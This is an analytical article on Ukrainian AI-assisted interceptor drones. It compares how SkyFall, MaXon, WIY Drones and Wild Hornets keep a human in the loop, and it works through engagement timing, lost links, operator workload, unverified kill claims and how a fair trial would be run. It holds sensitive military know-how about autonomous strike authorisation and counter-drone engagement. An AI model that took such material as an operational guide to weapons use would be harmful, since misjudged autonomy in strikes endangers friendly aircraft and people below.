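In the Ukrainian interceptor systems with a published procedure, a person still gives at least one order. SkyFall's pilot gives the strike order with the target on his screen. MaXon's operator gives it before the interceptor sets off towards the target, having seen only a radar track. Both arrangements count as human in the loop, although the two people decide with very different information.

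### SkyFall: two orders with the target in view

Varenikova's report, which Low republished, describes a full run of SkyFall's P1-SUN against a replica Shahed. The pilot controlled the takeoff manually. The software found the replica first and marked it with a green square. The pilot kept flying until he could make out its shape himself, then ordered the software to follow it and let go of the controls. When the interceptor had steered itself close enough to hit the replica, he pressed a button to order the strike.

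The pilot decides first which object the software should follow and then whether to permit a strike on it, pressing a separate button for each. Choosing the wrong object to follow should do little harm, because he gets a closer look before he has to press the second button. The green square may still sway him, a problem known as automation bias.

SkyFall has not said what the interceptor does if the pilot never presses the button, or whether he can call it back after he does. The demonstration is weak evidence of how carefully a pilot looks in combat, because the pilot had only one lightweight replica to find and knew it was coming.

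The pilot's role depends on the version of the drone as well as the model. In July 2026 SkyFall presented the P1-SUN JetKiller, a faster interceptor for use against jet-powered Shaheds. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *SkyFall представила дрон P1-SUN JetKiller* (2026), buyers can order it with a day or night camera, or in a version with an AI module that detects, follows and locks on to the target. Without the module, the pilot presumably does all of this by eye.

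### MaXon: one order at the start

MaXon's chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev, gave the most detailed account of the company's procedure to the Ukrainian outlet Defender Media. Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026) summarises the interview. One button launches the interceptor, which climbs to a set altitude and waits. The operator watches a screen fed by radar and selects a Shahed, and can choose the speed and method of approach. Once the operator presses Start, the interceptor flies on autopilot, and software from an unnamed Dutch company detects the target, tracks it and guides the interceptor to impact.

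The operator authorises an attack by pressing Start, not by launching this interceptor. It can cruise for up to 70 minutes, so an operator can launch it before a target appears. Solntsev adds that it has enough energy to break off from one target and chase another in the same flight. He does not say whether the second target needs a new order. It should need one for the system to remain human in the loop, because an approval covers a single engagement.

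The operator can cancel the attack at any moment after pressing Start, according to Brave1's account in UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*. How useful this is depends on what the operator can see, and it is unclear from the sources whether the interceptor's camera picture reaches the control station. Operators corrected the route in some test flights, according to Forsal.pl's *Ukraińcy znaleźli sposób na roje Shahedów. Ta broń zmieni oblicze wojny*, but they could have done that from a map. An operator with only the radar screen can cancel after a radio warning about a friendly aircraft, but has little chance of noticing that the software has locked on to the wrong object.

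Sources disagree about whether the operator detonates the charge. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża dron oparty na AI, który autonomicznie zestrzeliwuje rosyjskie Shahedy* (2026) says the operator takes over after lock-on and sets it off. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence writes that the system engages the target autonomously, and razomua.media's *One Click—and the Drone Flies Itself* says that "a person makes only one decision". Forsal.pl probably misread Brave1's statement, because it applies the phrase "human in the loop" to the detonation, while the other accounts of the statement apply it to the option to cancel.

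The operator may once have made a later check. Tech.eu's *MaXon Systems secures funding to build autonomous air defence* (February 2026) listed launch, target selection and engagement confirmation as the three actions in the company's workflow. Engagement confirmation may just have meant pressing the Start button. If it was a separate order given near the target, it was the only human check on what the camera had found, and MaXon had dropped it by June.

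### Strila and the remote Sting: a person at the end

The Strila of March 2026 flew itself to the threat area before a human took over. If the crew cancelled the mission, the drone could return to base, according to SlashGear. BGR's *Ukraine Just Got A Powerful New Fleet Of 15,000 Drones* adds that the operator takes control remotely.

By September WIY Drones, one of Strila's two makers, had automated more of the process. LB.ua's *WIY Drones представила автономну систему перехоплення повітряних цілей* (2026) cites a company press release that describes automatic take-off, flight to a chosen sector, recognition and tracking. The operator picks the priority target at the start, and at the end the pilot confirms the target and detonates the charge by hand. The report does not name the interceptor, but the system uses the same navigation and mapping products as the Strila.

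WIY Drones is working on removing this last step too. It says automatic detonation has passed internal tests but still needs refinement. Once it is ready, the operator would choose the target and supervise the mission, essentially as with MaXon, another Ukrainian manufacturer.

The Sting, made by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, is the manual system in this comparison. Its pilot wears goggles, flies the drone into the target and sets off the charge with a trigger, according to DroneXL (2026). A control system called Hornet Vision Ctrl now lets the pilot do this remotely. *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says* (Pakhnyuk, 2026) reports that more than ten manufacturers have added remote control to their interceptors, and that operators can work from Kyiv, Lviv or abroad.

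Wild Hornets demonstrated the system in April over a distance of 2,000 kilometres. Pakhnyuk places the operator in northern Ukraine, while UNN's *Ukraine demonstrated combat drone control at 2000 km* places the drone there and the operator abroad. Either way, the pilot makes the same decisions as a pilot in a nearby field and keeps the target in view until the end. The distance adds a delay and more connections that can fail.

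The table compares the procedures. "Unknown" means that no public source settles the point.

| System | Who selects the target | Who authorises the strike | Does that person see the target first? | Last moment to cancel | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1-SUN with AI module | Pilot, after the software marks it | Pilot, at close range | Yes, on video | The strike order; afterwards unknown | Unknown |
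| MaXon | Operator, on a radar screen | Operator, by pressing Start | No, only a radar track | Impact, according to Brave1 | Unknown |
| Strila, March 2026 | Unknown | Pilot, who flies the last part | Yes, on video | Unknown, probably the strike itself | For the Strila-2, software reportedly continues to the target |
| WIY Drones' system, September 2026 | Operator | Pilot, who confirms and detonates | Yes | Detonation | Unknown |
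| Sting, flown remotely | Crew; who in it is unknown | Pilot, who detonates by hand | Yes, on video | Detonation | Unknown |

### Approving a track, approving an image, failing to cancel

Suppose a Shahed is flying towards Kharkiv with two Ukrainian interceptors already behind it, and a MaXon operator sends a third. The operator has approved an attack on the object that the radar detected. When the third interceptor arrives, its camera may show three small aircraft, and the software selects which one to attack. If it selects a friendly interceptor, a log would record an approved engagement, although nobody approved a strike on that aircraft.

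A pilot who has to approve the image can catch this mistake if the objects are large enough on the screen to tell apart. Approving an image permits an attack on a particular object, not just on something at the location given by a track.

The radar operator, however, can see a track's direction, speed and altitude, and may know from neighbouring units where friendly aircraft are flying. This is better evidence of whose aircraft it is than the pilot's view of a shape a few pixels wide. The safest procedure would use both kinds of evidence. WIY Drones' September system comes close, because a person makes one decision from the air picture and another from the camera image, but making two decisions for every interception also makes it the slowest of the automated procedures.

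MaXon's system has a human in the loop because the operator presses Start, although Brave1 says the operator's power to cancel is what keeps a human in the loop. If a later version chose its own targets and the operator could only cancel, it would be a human-on-the-loop system, even if the cancel button worked reliably.

Failing to cancel a strike can arguably count as approving it. A supervisor has made a decision if they watch the screen, have time to think, know that the interceptor will strike unless stopped, and let it continue. Similarly, a committee chair who asks for objections and hears none takes the silence as consent.

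An interceptor receives no cancel command when a supervisor has considered the strike and allowed it, but also when the supervisor has looked away, is busy with another target or has lost the connection. Not cancelling is therefore better described as supervision than as approval, even if the supervisor did consider the strike.

A designer could narrow the difference by making the supervisor hold down a button throughout the final approach, with the interceptor breaking off as soon as the supervisor lets go. If the supervisor were absent, the interceptor would then break off instead of striking. This would work for one interceptor at a time, but it would defeat much of the purpose of letting one person run several.

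### Eighteen seconds or two

How late a person can decide depends on how quickly the two aircraft approach each other:

time left = distance ÷ closing speed

An interceptor flying at 300 km/h, 500 metres behind a Shahed flying at 200 km/h, closes at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, and reaches it in 18 seconds. If the same interceptor is 500 metres from a jet-powered drone approaching head-on at 500 km/h, they close at 800 km/h, or 222 metres per second, and meet in about 2.3 seconds.

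At 300 km/h, the interceptor cannot catch the jet from behind, so the operator cannot have the longer time that a chase would give. Even chasing a propeller-driven Shahed can be slow. Tech Wars, a newsletter on military technology, gives the example of a 200 km/h interceptor closing on a 185 km/h Shahed at only 15 km/h, and notes that most good interceptions come from an angle or, ideally, head-on.

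SkyFall's demonstration pilot waited until the target's shape was clear. On the example camera with a 60-degree view, the shape may be clear at about 100 metres. From there, an interceptor takes another 3.6 seconds to reach the target in a chase and 0.45 seconds head-on, so a person has time to give a considered strike order only in a chase.

Seeing the target from further away would give the pilot more time, but the distances soon become impractical. To have 18 seconds before a head-on meeting, the pilot would have to see the target at 4 kilometres, where its wings would span less than one pixel. A lens with a 10-degree field of view would increase the span to about 5 pixels. SkyFall claims that the JetKiller can detect and lock on to a target at up to 1 kilometre. If the JetKiller is flying at its top speed of 370 km/h towards a drone approaching at 500 km/h, that distance gives the pilot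 about 4 seconds to notice the mark, judge it and press a button.

Deciding earlier gives the operator more time. Tech.eu reports a proven range of 16 kilometres for MaXon's detection unit. A Shahed flying straight at the unit at 200 km/h takes almost 5 minutes to cover that distance, and a jet at 500 km/h takes just under 2. The interceptor's flight takes up part of this time, but the operator can still compare tracks or ask a neighbouring unit what it has in the air. However, an operator who decides this early has no picture of the target.

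This problem is growing because jets make up more of each attack. In July, Babel's *SkyFall представила нову версію дрона-перехоплювача P1-SUN, який збиває реактивні Shahed* reported a Ukrainian Air Force estimate that 15 to 20% of the Shaheds Russia launched had jet engines. In the last full week of November, jets made up about 59% of attack drones and decoys in the General Staff's figures. Some are faster than the one in the example, reaching 600 km/h according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine has 'successfully tested' new interceptor against Russian jet-powered drones, Zelensky says*. Faster drones can also leave mobile fire groups, which shoot from the ground, with six seconds to react instead of about a minute, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*.

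Faster interceptors could move the decision back towards the end of the interception. Shephard's *Quantum Systems details 480km/h Ukrainian interceptor as production scales up* describes a model called SPYS. At 480 km/h, it could chase a jet flying at 400 km/h and would take about 22 seconds to close the last 500 metres, slightly longer than in the chase above. Against a jet at 500 km/h, it would still have to attack from the front or at an angle, and head-on it would cover the same distance in only 1.8 seconds. More speed gives the pilot more time only if the interceptor is faster than its target. An air force that wants a person to approve the image therefore has a reason to buy faster interceptors, apart from the extra targets they could catch.

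For a remote pilot, the delay in the connection takes up part of the remaining time. A signal in optical fibre needs only about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres and back, so most of the delay probably comes from processing the video and passing it through networks. Wild Hornets claims low latency but gives no figure. If the total delay were 200 milliseconds, the two aircraft would come 5.6 metres closer in that time in the chase and 44 metres closer in the head-on case. A pilot can allow for the smaller error, but with the larger one, choosing the moment of detonation by eye would be mostly luck.

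### When the link fails

The manufacturers have said very little about what their interceptors do when the radio link fails. The clearest statement is about the Strila-2. According to Головне в Україні, its software will fly the drone to the target by itself if jamming cuts contact with the operator.

It is unclear from this March claim how the attack would end. Under the procedure WIY Drones described in September, the pilot detonates the charge by hand, and a drone without a link cannot receive that command. It would have to destroy the target by colliding with it or detonate automatically, and the company was still refining automatic detonation in September.

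If an interceptor loses its link, whether it should continue depends on which orders it has already received. If MaXon's operator has pressed Start, that approval still holds. If a P1-SUN loses contact after the order to follow but before the order to strike, nobody has approved a strike, and continuing to the target would remove the human from the decision. A rule that lets the interceptor finish an attack only if it has already received the strike order would prevent this. SkyFall has not said whether its software follows such a rule.

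The link is also likely to fail in the last seconds before impact, when the camera picture is at its best. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia has begun mounting jammers on its Shaheds. If such a jammer works on the interceptor's control frequency, its signal at the interceptor quadruples each time the distance between the two aircraft halves, while the ground station's signal hardly changes. The promise that an operator can cancel at any moment is therefore least reliable just before the strike.

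Breaking off is also risky, because the interceptor may come down with its charge still live. Bower and Martire want crews to have standard actions for a lost link, as they do for preflight checks. Their course required pilots to fly home parallel to the take-off direction and keep clear of friendly personnel, so that a drone that lost its link or a motor would be less likely to fall on them. If no strike order has arrived, breaking off is clearly the better default over open country. The choice is harder over a city. A Shahed that gets through will usually do more damage than a falling interceptor, but a mistaken strike could bring a friendly aircraft down on the people below.

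Remote control adds an internet connection between the pilot and the ground station, which communicates with the drone by radio. SkyFall's own remote system needs a stable internet connection, according to Головне в Україні. If only the internet connection fails, someone at the launch site could in principle take over. But one attraction of remote control is that the pilot can be somewhere else, and the manufacturers have not said whether a qualified pilot must also be at the site.

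### Launching on a radar alert

In June, SkyFall was testing launch on a radar alert. This goes further than the automatic take-off in WIY Drones' system, where the software flies the drone only after a person has picked the target.

An automatic launch doesn't have to remove human approval. MaXon's interceptor currently needs a person to launch it, but it already waits in the air for a target. If radar triggered the launch and a person still had to select the target, the system would keep a human in the loop and the crew would save time. If a crew normally took 30 seconds to launch after an alert, a jet at 500 km/h would travel 4.2 kilometres in that time, a large part of a small radar's coverage.

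The main drawback of this kind of automatic launch is false alarms. A flock of birds or a friendly drone could trigger the launch of several interceptors, which would then occupy airspace and radio channels when the real attack arrived. Crowded airspace also makes friendly fire more likely, but a launch alone is not an attack. The danger is much greater if the interceptor also strikes without a further order, because a radar error then leads to an attack.

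Military Times' *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors* (2026) reports that Powerus, a start-up in South Carolina, sells an interceptor called the Guardian 2 that launches towards a radar target and leaves the final phase to a pilot. The company's Guardian 3, unveiled in October, launches on a radar cue, then detects and strikes the drone autonomously. Brett Velicovich, the company's president, said this would "take the human error out of it".

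He argues that Ukraine can rely on manual control because it has whole brigades of experienced drone pilots, which other countries lack. This is a fair reason to automate the flying, but a weaker one to automate permission to strike, which takes no flying skill. Velicovich did not say whether anyone has to approve a Guardian 3 strike or can stop it, so the description "fully autonomous" leaves open whether the human is in, on or out of the loop.

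### One operator, several interceptors

A SkyFall pilot handles one interception at a time. MaXon's procedure should allow more, because the operator's hands are free after pressing Start, and Forsal.pl reports that one crew can run several interceptors and divide the targets among them. But the published trials involved single targets, according to razomua.media, and Tech.eu listed control of several interceptors among MaXon's future plans. Solntsev also wants one operator to run launch stations in different places from tens or hundreds of kilometres away. He compares this to a Patriot battery, where one command post directs several launchers.

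The time that each operator would have in a mass attack follows from a short calculation:

seconds per approval = operators × length of the attack in seconds ÷ number of approvals

Suppose 200 propeller-driven Shaheds reach the Kyiv area within 20 minutes. This is a severe case, since BGR gives about the same number of attack drones for a whole day across Ukraine in March. Suppose also that stopping each Shahed takes 1.5 interceptors on average, because some miss, and that each interceptor needs one approval. That makes 300 approvals in 1,200 seconds.

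Solntsev estimates that 20 to 25 MaXon systems could protect Kyiv. With 25 systems and one operator for each, every operator would have 100 seconds per approval. Five operators at a central post would each have 20 seconds, and a single operator would have 4. These averages assume a steady stream of drones, but a real attack would have busier moments.

The operator also has to watch the interceptors already on their way. If each flies 15 kilometres at 225 km/h, it is in the air for 4 minutes after approval. Dividing those 240 seconds by the time between approvals gives the number of approved attacks one operator could still cancel at any moment.

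| Operators | Seconds per approval | Approved interceptors in flight per operator |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 20 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 60 |

With 25 operators, each can follow two or three flights, and each approval can be a real decision. With five, an operator can probably still compare a track with its neighbours before pressing Start, but can hardly supervise twelve interceptors at once. A single operator can only click through the approvals as fast as possible. As an army cuts the number of operators, the option to cancel loses its value before the initial approval does, so the cuts first weaken systems that rely on cancelling.

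A procedure like SkyFall's would do worse under these assumptions. It needs two orders for each interceptor, which halves the time available for each order, and the pilot also has to fly the approach by hand.

Radio channels set another limit. Bower and Martire found that only about six to eight drones can operate in one area in the 5.8 GHz band, which their course's interceptors used, before congestion becomes serious. In the example, 60 approved interceptors are in the air at once, however many operators there are. Automation makes such numbers more practical because interceptors that steer themselves don't need continuous video, but operators may then have no pictures to help them decide whether to cancel.

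Central control can give the busiest operators more time to judge each attack by letting all operators share the work, as long as the army doesn't use it to cut the number of operators. Suppose half of the 200 drones fly through the sectors of just 5 of the 25 operators. Those five have 40 seconds per approval, while the others have 160. If all 25 can approve attacks in any sector, each has 100 seconds.

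No manufacturer or ministry has explained what happens when operators can't approve strikes fast enough. DroneXL asked in June whether human approval could still work on a night with 2,000 drones. One possible answer is to let an operator approve every track in a given corridor with a single command. That could be defensible over a stretch of border where no friendly aircraft fly. It would be harder to defend over a city full of Ukrainian interceptors, because the operator would be approving only the area, and the software would decide what to attack in it.

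## How well do these systems perform in combat?

Makers of interceptor drones publish kill counts far more often than success rates. A kill count is hard to judge without the number of launches, since 30 downed Shaheds would be an excellent result from 40 launches but a poor one from 400. Most published results for AI-assisted interceptors are counts and videos from the companies that built the drones or the agencies that backed them.

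### SkyFall's dozens of strikes

SkyFall itself reports "dozens" of AI-assisted strikes between November 2025 and June 2026. TSN's *Стало відомо, скільки «Шахедів» збили дрони-перехоплювачі P1-SUN* (2026) reports that the P1-SUN shot down more than 3,500 Shaheds over roughly the same period. If "dozens" means 24 to 99, AI-assisted strikes made up about 1 to 3% of that total. Pilots steering by hand shot down the rest, so the P1-SUN's record is mainly evidence of what people can do with a fast, cheap drone.

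The AI module is an optional extra, and SkyFall may have delivered few of them by June, so the small share does not show that the software works badly. But the figure leaves out failed attempts, and "strike" could mean an attack rather than a hit. It is also unclear when crews switched the software on. If they did so mostly on clear nights, even a complete list of hits and misses would make the software look better than it is.

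Manufacturers' totals also need checking. Hubina (2026), in *Ukrainian-made Sting interceptors shot down over 3,000 Russian Shaheds and Gerberas*, reports Wild Hornets' claim that its Sting shot down more than 3,000 Shaheds and Gerberas (cheap Russian drones often used as decoys) in May 2026 alone. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian air defence intercepted almost 92% of drones during large-scale attacks* (2026) says that Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, put the May total for all interceptor drones at more than 3,500. That leaves about 500 kills for all other manufacturers combined, although the P1-SUN alone averaged nearly 600 a month. Both May totals are minimums, so the figures do not strictly contradict each other, but they leave very little room for other models. Perhaps two crews sometimes claim the same Shahed, or Wild Hornets counts kills that the army does not.

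One military unit, the 7th Air Assault Corps, has reported how many drones it targeted as well as how many it shot down. It says its new interceptors helped shoot down 9 of 16 Shaheds in September, probably of 2025, but does not mention AI. Nine of 16 is 56%, but with so few targets the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%. The corps counted Shaheds rather than launches, so its crews may have used several interceptors on each one.

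National figures are much higher, but they don't measure how well these systems perform. Ukraine shot down 90% of the attack drones and decoys in June's mass attacks, according to Censor.NET's *Air defense intercepted nearly 5,300 missiles and drones in June, almost 90%* (2026), but this covers air defence as a whole. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Interceptor Drones Double Kill Rate as Shahed Attacks Rise 35%*, Fedorov says that the share of Shaheds downed by interceptor drones doubled in four months. Crews could have achieved that by launching more interceptors.

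### MaXon's tests in Kharkiv Oblast

MaXon tested its system in combat with the 12th Separate Special Purpose Center, a Ukrainian military unit. According to DroneXL, Solntsev claims "several" confirmed Shahed kills, and Brave1 released a video as confirmation. A named unit's involvement makes the claim more credible than the company's word alone, but Brave1 is not an independent source because it had backed the company.

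*Ukrainian-made interceptor drones are already autonomously take down Shahed-type UAVs*, published by the official military outlet ArmyInform, calls the technology effective but gives no success rate. None of these accounts gives the number of launches or misses, so the tests show that the system can down a Shahed but not how often it succeeds.

Sources disagree about when the system made its first interception. DroneXL dates the first confirmed interceptions to 8 June 2026, the day Fedorov announced the system. But UNITED24 Media writes that Brave1 reported on the system on 22 May, when it had already passed its combat trials. The article's number comes just after that of the outlet's piece on Fedorov's 21 May statement, which supports the earlier date. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Autonomous Technology to Hunt Down Shahed Drones* also describes the combat tests as already complete when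 Brave1 published its video. The first interception therefore most likely took place on or before 22 May.

An even earlier date is possible but unlikely. Forsal.pl mentions preliminary combat tests in the Kyiv and Chernihiv regions in mid-2025 but does not report a kill from them. Those tests probably involved an older design, since MaXon was still developing interceptors that would launch from tethered balloons in August 2025, according to Defence Blog. It built the present aircraft essentially from scratch after dropping that idea.

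MaXon's main argument for automation is that piloted interceptors do much worse in bad weather or with an inexperienced pilot. Dnes.bg's *Само 3500 долара* reports that the company noticed this during its 2025 trials. The observation is plausible, but MaXon would have to publish results from bad nights as well as good ones to show that its own system does better.

The same article quotes a sergeant with the call sign "Pegasus", from the 413th "Raid" regiment, who considers the last part of the attack the easier problem. He says it is harder to get the interceptor to the target area and into position. His point limits how much better recognition can achieve:

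chance of a kill = chance of reaching the target × chance of finding and hitting it from there

Suppose a crew's interceptors reach the target on half of launches and then hit it 60% of the time, for an overall hit rate of 30%. Software that takes over only near the target can't help more interceptors get there, so even perfect recognition and steering would raise the overall rate to 50% at most. MaXon also automates the flight to the target, so it could in principle improve both the chance of reaching the target and the chance of hitting it.

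### Zirka and the jet drone

The most publicised AI-assisted success against a jet is one interception in autumn 2026. An upgraded Zirka interceptor from the Ukrainian company NOCTIS destroyed a jet-powered Geran-5 at 3,500 metres while flying at about 400 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *Upgraded ZIRKA Interceptor Drone Destroys Geran-5 at 400 km/h* (2026). The project that developed the drone announced the kill on social media. The crew belonged to the 412th Nemesis Brigade, whose personnel had worked on the Zirka from the start, so the user was not independent of the developer.

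Often, only the manufacturer has recorded a new interceptor's first success. This was the case for the Nexis, and razomua.media's *Nexis shot down Shahed at 250+ km/h* calls it the standard situation and says that the army verifies such claims later. The Zirka video is still reasonable evidence that one Geran-5 went down, but it is weaker evidence of what the software contributed. Militarnyi infers from the footage that the upgraded version has the vision system, and Zoria (2026), in *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone*, writes that the crew mostly managed the closing speed. The number of earlier failures is missing, and El Español's *Zirka, el dron ucraniano con inteligencia artificial* (2026) notes that the location and operating conditions are not public.

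If the Zirka caught the Geran-5 from behind at 400 km/h, the Geran-5 must have been flying slower than that, so this kill does not show that a Zirka could catch the fastest Russian jets.

In June 2026 a platoon commander named Roman shot down two jet-powered Shaheds a few hours apart with Sting interceptors, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldier downs two jet-powered Shahed UAVs with interceptor drones* (2026). Stings are usually operated manually, so downing a jet-powered drone doesn't prove that an interceptor needs AI. Roman's unit started its interceptor crew in October 2025 and had downed 500 Shaheds by early June, and a crew this skilled could get good results with almost any new equipment.

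Fedirko, whom Janes quotes on jet-powered drones, says that many interceptors that exceed 350 km/h tend to steer towards the jet's engine because they carry infrared sensors. Their success may therefore depend more on the engine's hot exhaust and their own speed than on a network trained on thousands of videos to recognise shapes.

*Shahed interceptor with auto-guidance*, the maker's product page for Zirka, claims that machine vision increases interception effectiveness against highly manoeuvrable targets "by up to 60%". That figure is a maximum, and the page gives neither a starting rate nor a method. If pilots hit 30% of such targets without the software, an increase of 60% would raise the rate to 48%, while an increase of 60 percentage points would raise it to 90%. NV's *Скорость до 400 км/ч. Что известно о новом украинском дроне-перехватчике Zirka* repeats the claim in Russian wording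 that can also mean an increase *to* 60%.

The product page lists one Zirka at $2,500 and a successful interception at $5,000, which implies two interceptors per Shahed. That ratio comes from a military rule of thumb that a sure hit takes two or more munitions, so it is a planning assumption rather than a measured hit rate of 50%.

### What 95 percent and 70 percent measure

MaXon's 95% figure is the share of the interception process that the software carries out, so it doesn't measure how often interceptors hit their targets. A manually flown Sting can hit its target with almost no automation.

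DroneXL writes that the Kharkiv test logged "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions". The article adds that pilots made minor manual corrections, so the figure probably means that software did 90 to 95% of the work in each interception, not that nine out of ten interceptions needed no pilot.

MaXon's 95% automation figure is easy to mistake for a success rate because several success rates are also 95%. Euromaidan Press reports both MaXon's figure and, in the same article, that Russia loses 95% of its Shaheds to Ukrainian interception. The second figure, like the national rates for May and June, describes the whole air defence.

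DroneXL also reports a "confirmed" hit rate of 95% for one type of interceptor, the Merops, without saying who confirmed it. That rate applies only after a pilot has brought the drone within sight of its target. If pilots managed that on 60% of launches, for example, the hit rate per launch would be 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%.

The 70% figure concerns Avengers, the recognition software from the team behind DELTA. It is supposed to be the share of enemy targets that the software detects in DELTA's video, most of which shows the ground. This is a measure of recall, so it doesn't include the rate of false alarms. A reconnaissance drone can also circle over a tank for minutes while someone on the ground checks the mark, whereas an interceptor may have only seconds to find a fast target a few pixels wide. A network that finds 70% of vehicles in reconnaissance video could therefore find a far higher or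 lower share of Shaheds from an interceptor.

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the US think-tank CSIS, gives similar figures. Based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, it reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strike drones from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The study calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but its ranges imply a factor of 3.5 to 8, so they are best treated as rough estimates. They also mostly concern attacks on the ground, where landing within a "reasonable radius" can count as success, whereas an interceptor has to hit its target or explode very close to it.

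### The doubts of 2025 and what has changed

The best-known sceptical assessment is *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, in which the Institute for the Study of War, a US think-tank, concluded in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. One of its examples was the Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone with automatic lock-on. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle but turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

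A Ukrainian manufacturer reported similar problems in May 2025. After almost two years of testing, he called the technology "raw" and said it worked poorly on the small drones used along the front. These drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. He found that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly longer distances.

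Before that assessment, CSIS had put the average recognition distance in combat higher, at 1 kilometre, and at up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. The two accounts may describe different cameras and targets. On the example camera with a 60-degree view, an armoured vehicle 7 metres long spans about 8 pixels at 1 kilometre, while a Shahed's wings span fewer than 3, so neither account's range applies directly to interceptors.

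The two think-tanks largely agreed about autonomy. CSIS found only partial autonomy in Ukraine. Software could recognise a target, follow it or navigate, but it typically did not find, select and attack one by itself. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

Events in 2026 have made part of this out of date. MaXon's single-order procedure does much more than follow a target that a pilot has already lined up. According to Головне в Україні, Zirka's developer claims automatic detection at up to 1 kilometre, and in July it was planning a second version with thermal optics that would have a range of 2 kilometres. These are the developer's own figures, but videos of interceptions are good evidence that machine vision can cope with at least some fast-moving targets. Part of the progress is probably because a drone against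 open sky is easier to pick out than a vehicle among trees and wreckage.

The doubt about scale remained valid for longer. In June 2026, a year after the institute's assessment, AI-assisted strikes were still only a few percent of the P1-SUN's total by the estimate above. CSIS's description of partial autonomy also still fits, because a person selects MaXon's target, although that person now has much less to do. The Lancet's failure remains relevant because videos of successful interceptions don't show how often an interceptor locks on to the wrong object, and the companies have not published that rate.

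### A fair test

A fair test would compare AI-assisted and manual crews under the same conditions and count every launch. Both groups should fly the same model of interceptor, so that the effect of the software can be separated from that of a faster airframe. For each radar alert, a random draw would decide whether the crew may switch on the recognition software. This would spread weather, darkness, jet-powered targets and skilled pilots about evenly between the groups. If crews decided for themselves, they might save the software for easy targets or use it only when they were already struggling.

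Observers would record each stage of the engagement. They would need to set the definitions beforehand, especially for a *false lock*, in which the interceptor starts to follow something other than its assigned target, such as a bird or a friendly drone. The table gives invented results for 400 launches in each group.

| | AI-assisted | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | 400 | 400 |
| Reached the target area | 280 | 280 |
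| Recognised the target | 224 | 168 |
| Hit the target | 160 | 136 |
| Missed after recognising it | 64 | 32 |
| False locks | 12 | 3 |
| Hits per recognition | 71% | 81% |
| Hits per launch | 40% | 34% |

In this example, the AI-assisted crews get more hits per launch than the manual crews but hit a smaller share of the targets they recognise, because the software finds more of the difficult targets, which are harder to hit. Hits per launch is the better measure for air defence, because a Shahed that nobody recognises still reaches the city. But a single success rate would not show that the AI-assisted crews also have four times as many false locks, any one of which could bring down a friendly aircraft.

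Even with 800 launches, a gap of 6 percentage points could still be due to chance. A test needs about 1,000 launches per group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of that size, and more if many take place on the same few nights in the same weather. At 3,500 kills in six months, P1-SUN crews make at least 19 launches a day, so they could complete the 2,000 launches needed for two groups within three and a half months, and sooner if many launches miss.

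Someone other than the manufacturer should judge the results. Judges could match each claimed kill with a radar track that ends at the right place and time, so that two crews aren't both credited with the same Shahed. They should review each interceptor's video without knowing which group the interceptor was in, as far as the footage allows. False locks on friendly aircraft would be too rare and too dangerous to study only in combat, so a second set of flights on a test range should include birds, friendly drones and empty sky.

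Testing the software by randomly choosing which crews get it would not leave Ukrainian crews worse equipped as a group than they are now, because they already fly both with and without it. The organisers could also stop the trial early if one group did clearly better, so that crews defending a city would not go without useful software for longer than necessary. None of the results from SkyFall, MaXon or Zirka comes from a randomised trial.

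## Does human confirmation catch the machine's mistakes?

Interceptor makers have not published how often pilots notice when the software locks on to the wrong object. The best evidence on human checking comes from larger air-defence systems, whose operators have confirmed a computer's judgements for decades, and from experiments in which people identify aircraft with a computer's advice. This evidence suggests that people catch a machine's mistakes mainly when they have information the machine lacks.

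### What can go wrong

The least serious mistake is to attack a bird, though this still wastes an interceptor and may drop a live charge on people below. Attacking a decoy is a smaller misidentification, because the decoy is hostile, but it may leave the crew with no interceptor for the Shahed behind it. A pilot who sees the target close up can probably recognise a bird by its wingbeat, but has little chance of recognising a decoy that resembles a Shahed.

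Attacking a *friendly drone* usually costs a few thousand dollars, plus the damage done by any Shahed it was chasing. Attacking a *crewed aircraft* is by far the worst mistake, because it can kill everyone on board, and in a country at peace the aircraft could be an airliner. It is also the easiest mistake to prevent without a camera, because armies and airlines know where they have sent their aircraft.

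A *lock that jumps* can cause any of these mistakes even after the pilot has decided correctly. For example, the pilot approves a strike on a Shahed, another object crosses the picture, and the software follows that object instead. The earlier approval doesn't prevent this, so someone must still be watching and able to cancel the strike.

### Shape and ownership

At SkyFall's demonstration, the network marked the company's own triangular replica drone as a target. That was the right output for a test, and a better network would have done the same, because an aircraft's outline does not show who launched it. Painted markings might show this, but not when the whole wingspan covers a few pixels, and hardly ever at night.

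Armies therefore use other information to establish ownership. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) distinguishes "positive" identification, which is generally electronic, from "procedural" identification, which relies on tactics and agreed ways of operating. In a briefing on friendly-fire incidents, the US Army said the electronic methods had "low reliability" and urged crews to use procedural ones.

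The best-known electronic method is identification friend or foe (IFF). A ground station or another aircraft sends a radio signal, and the aircraft's transponder automatically replies with a code. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders break and crews sometimes have the wrong codes. Cheap interceptors probably carry no military transponder, since it would add cost and weight, and the enemy could recover it from a wreck.

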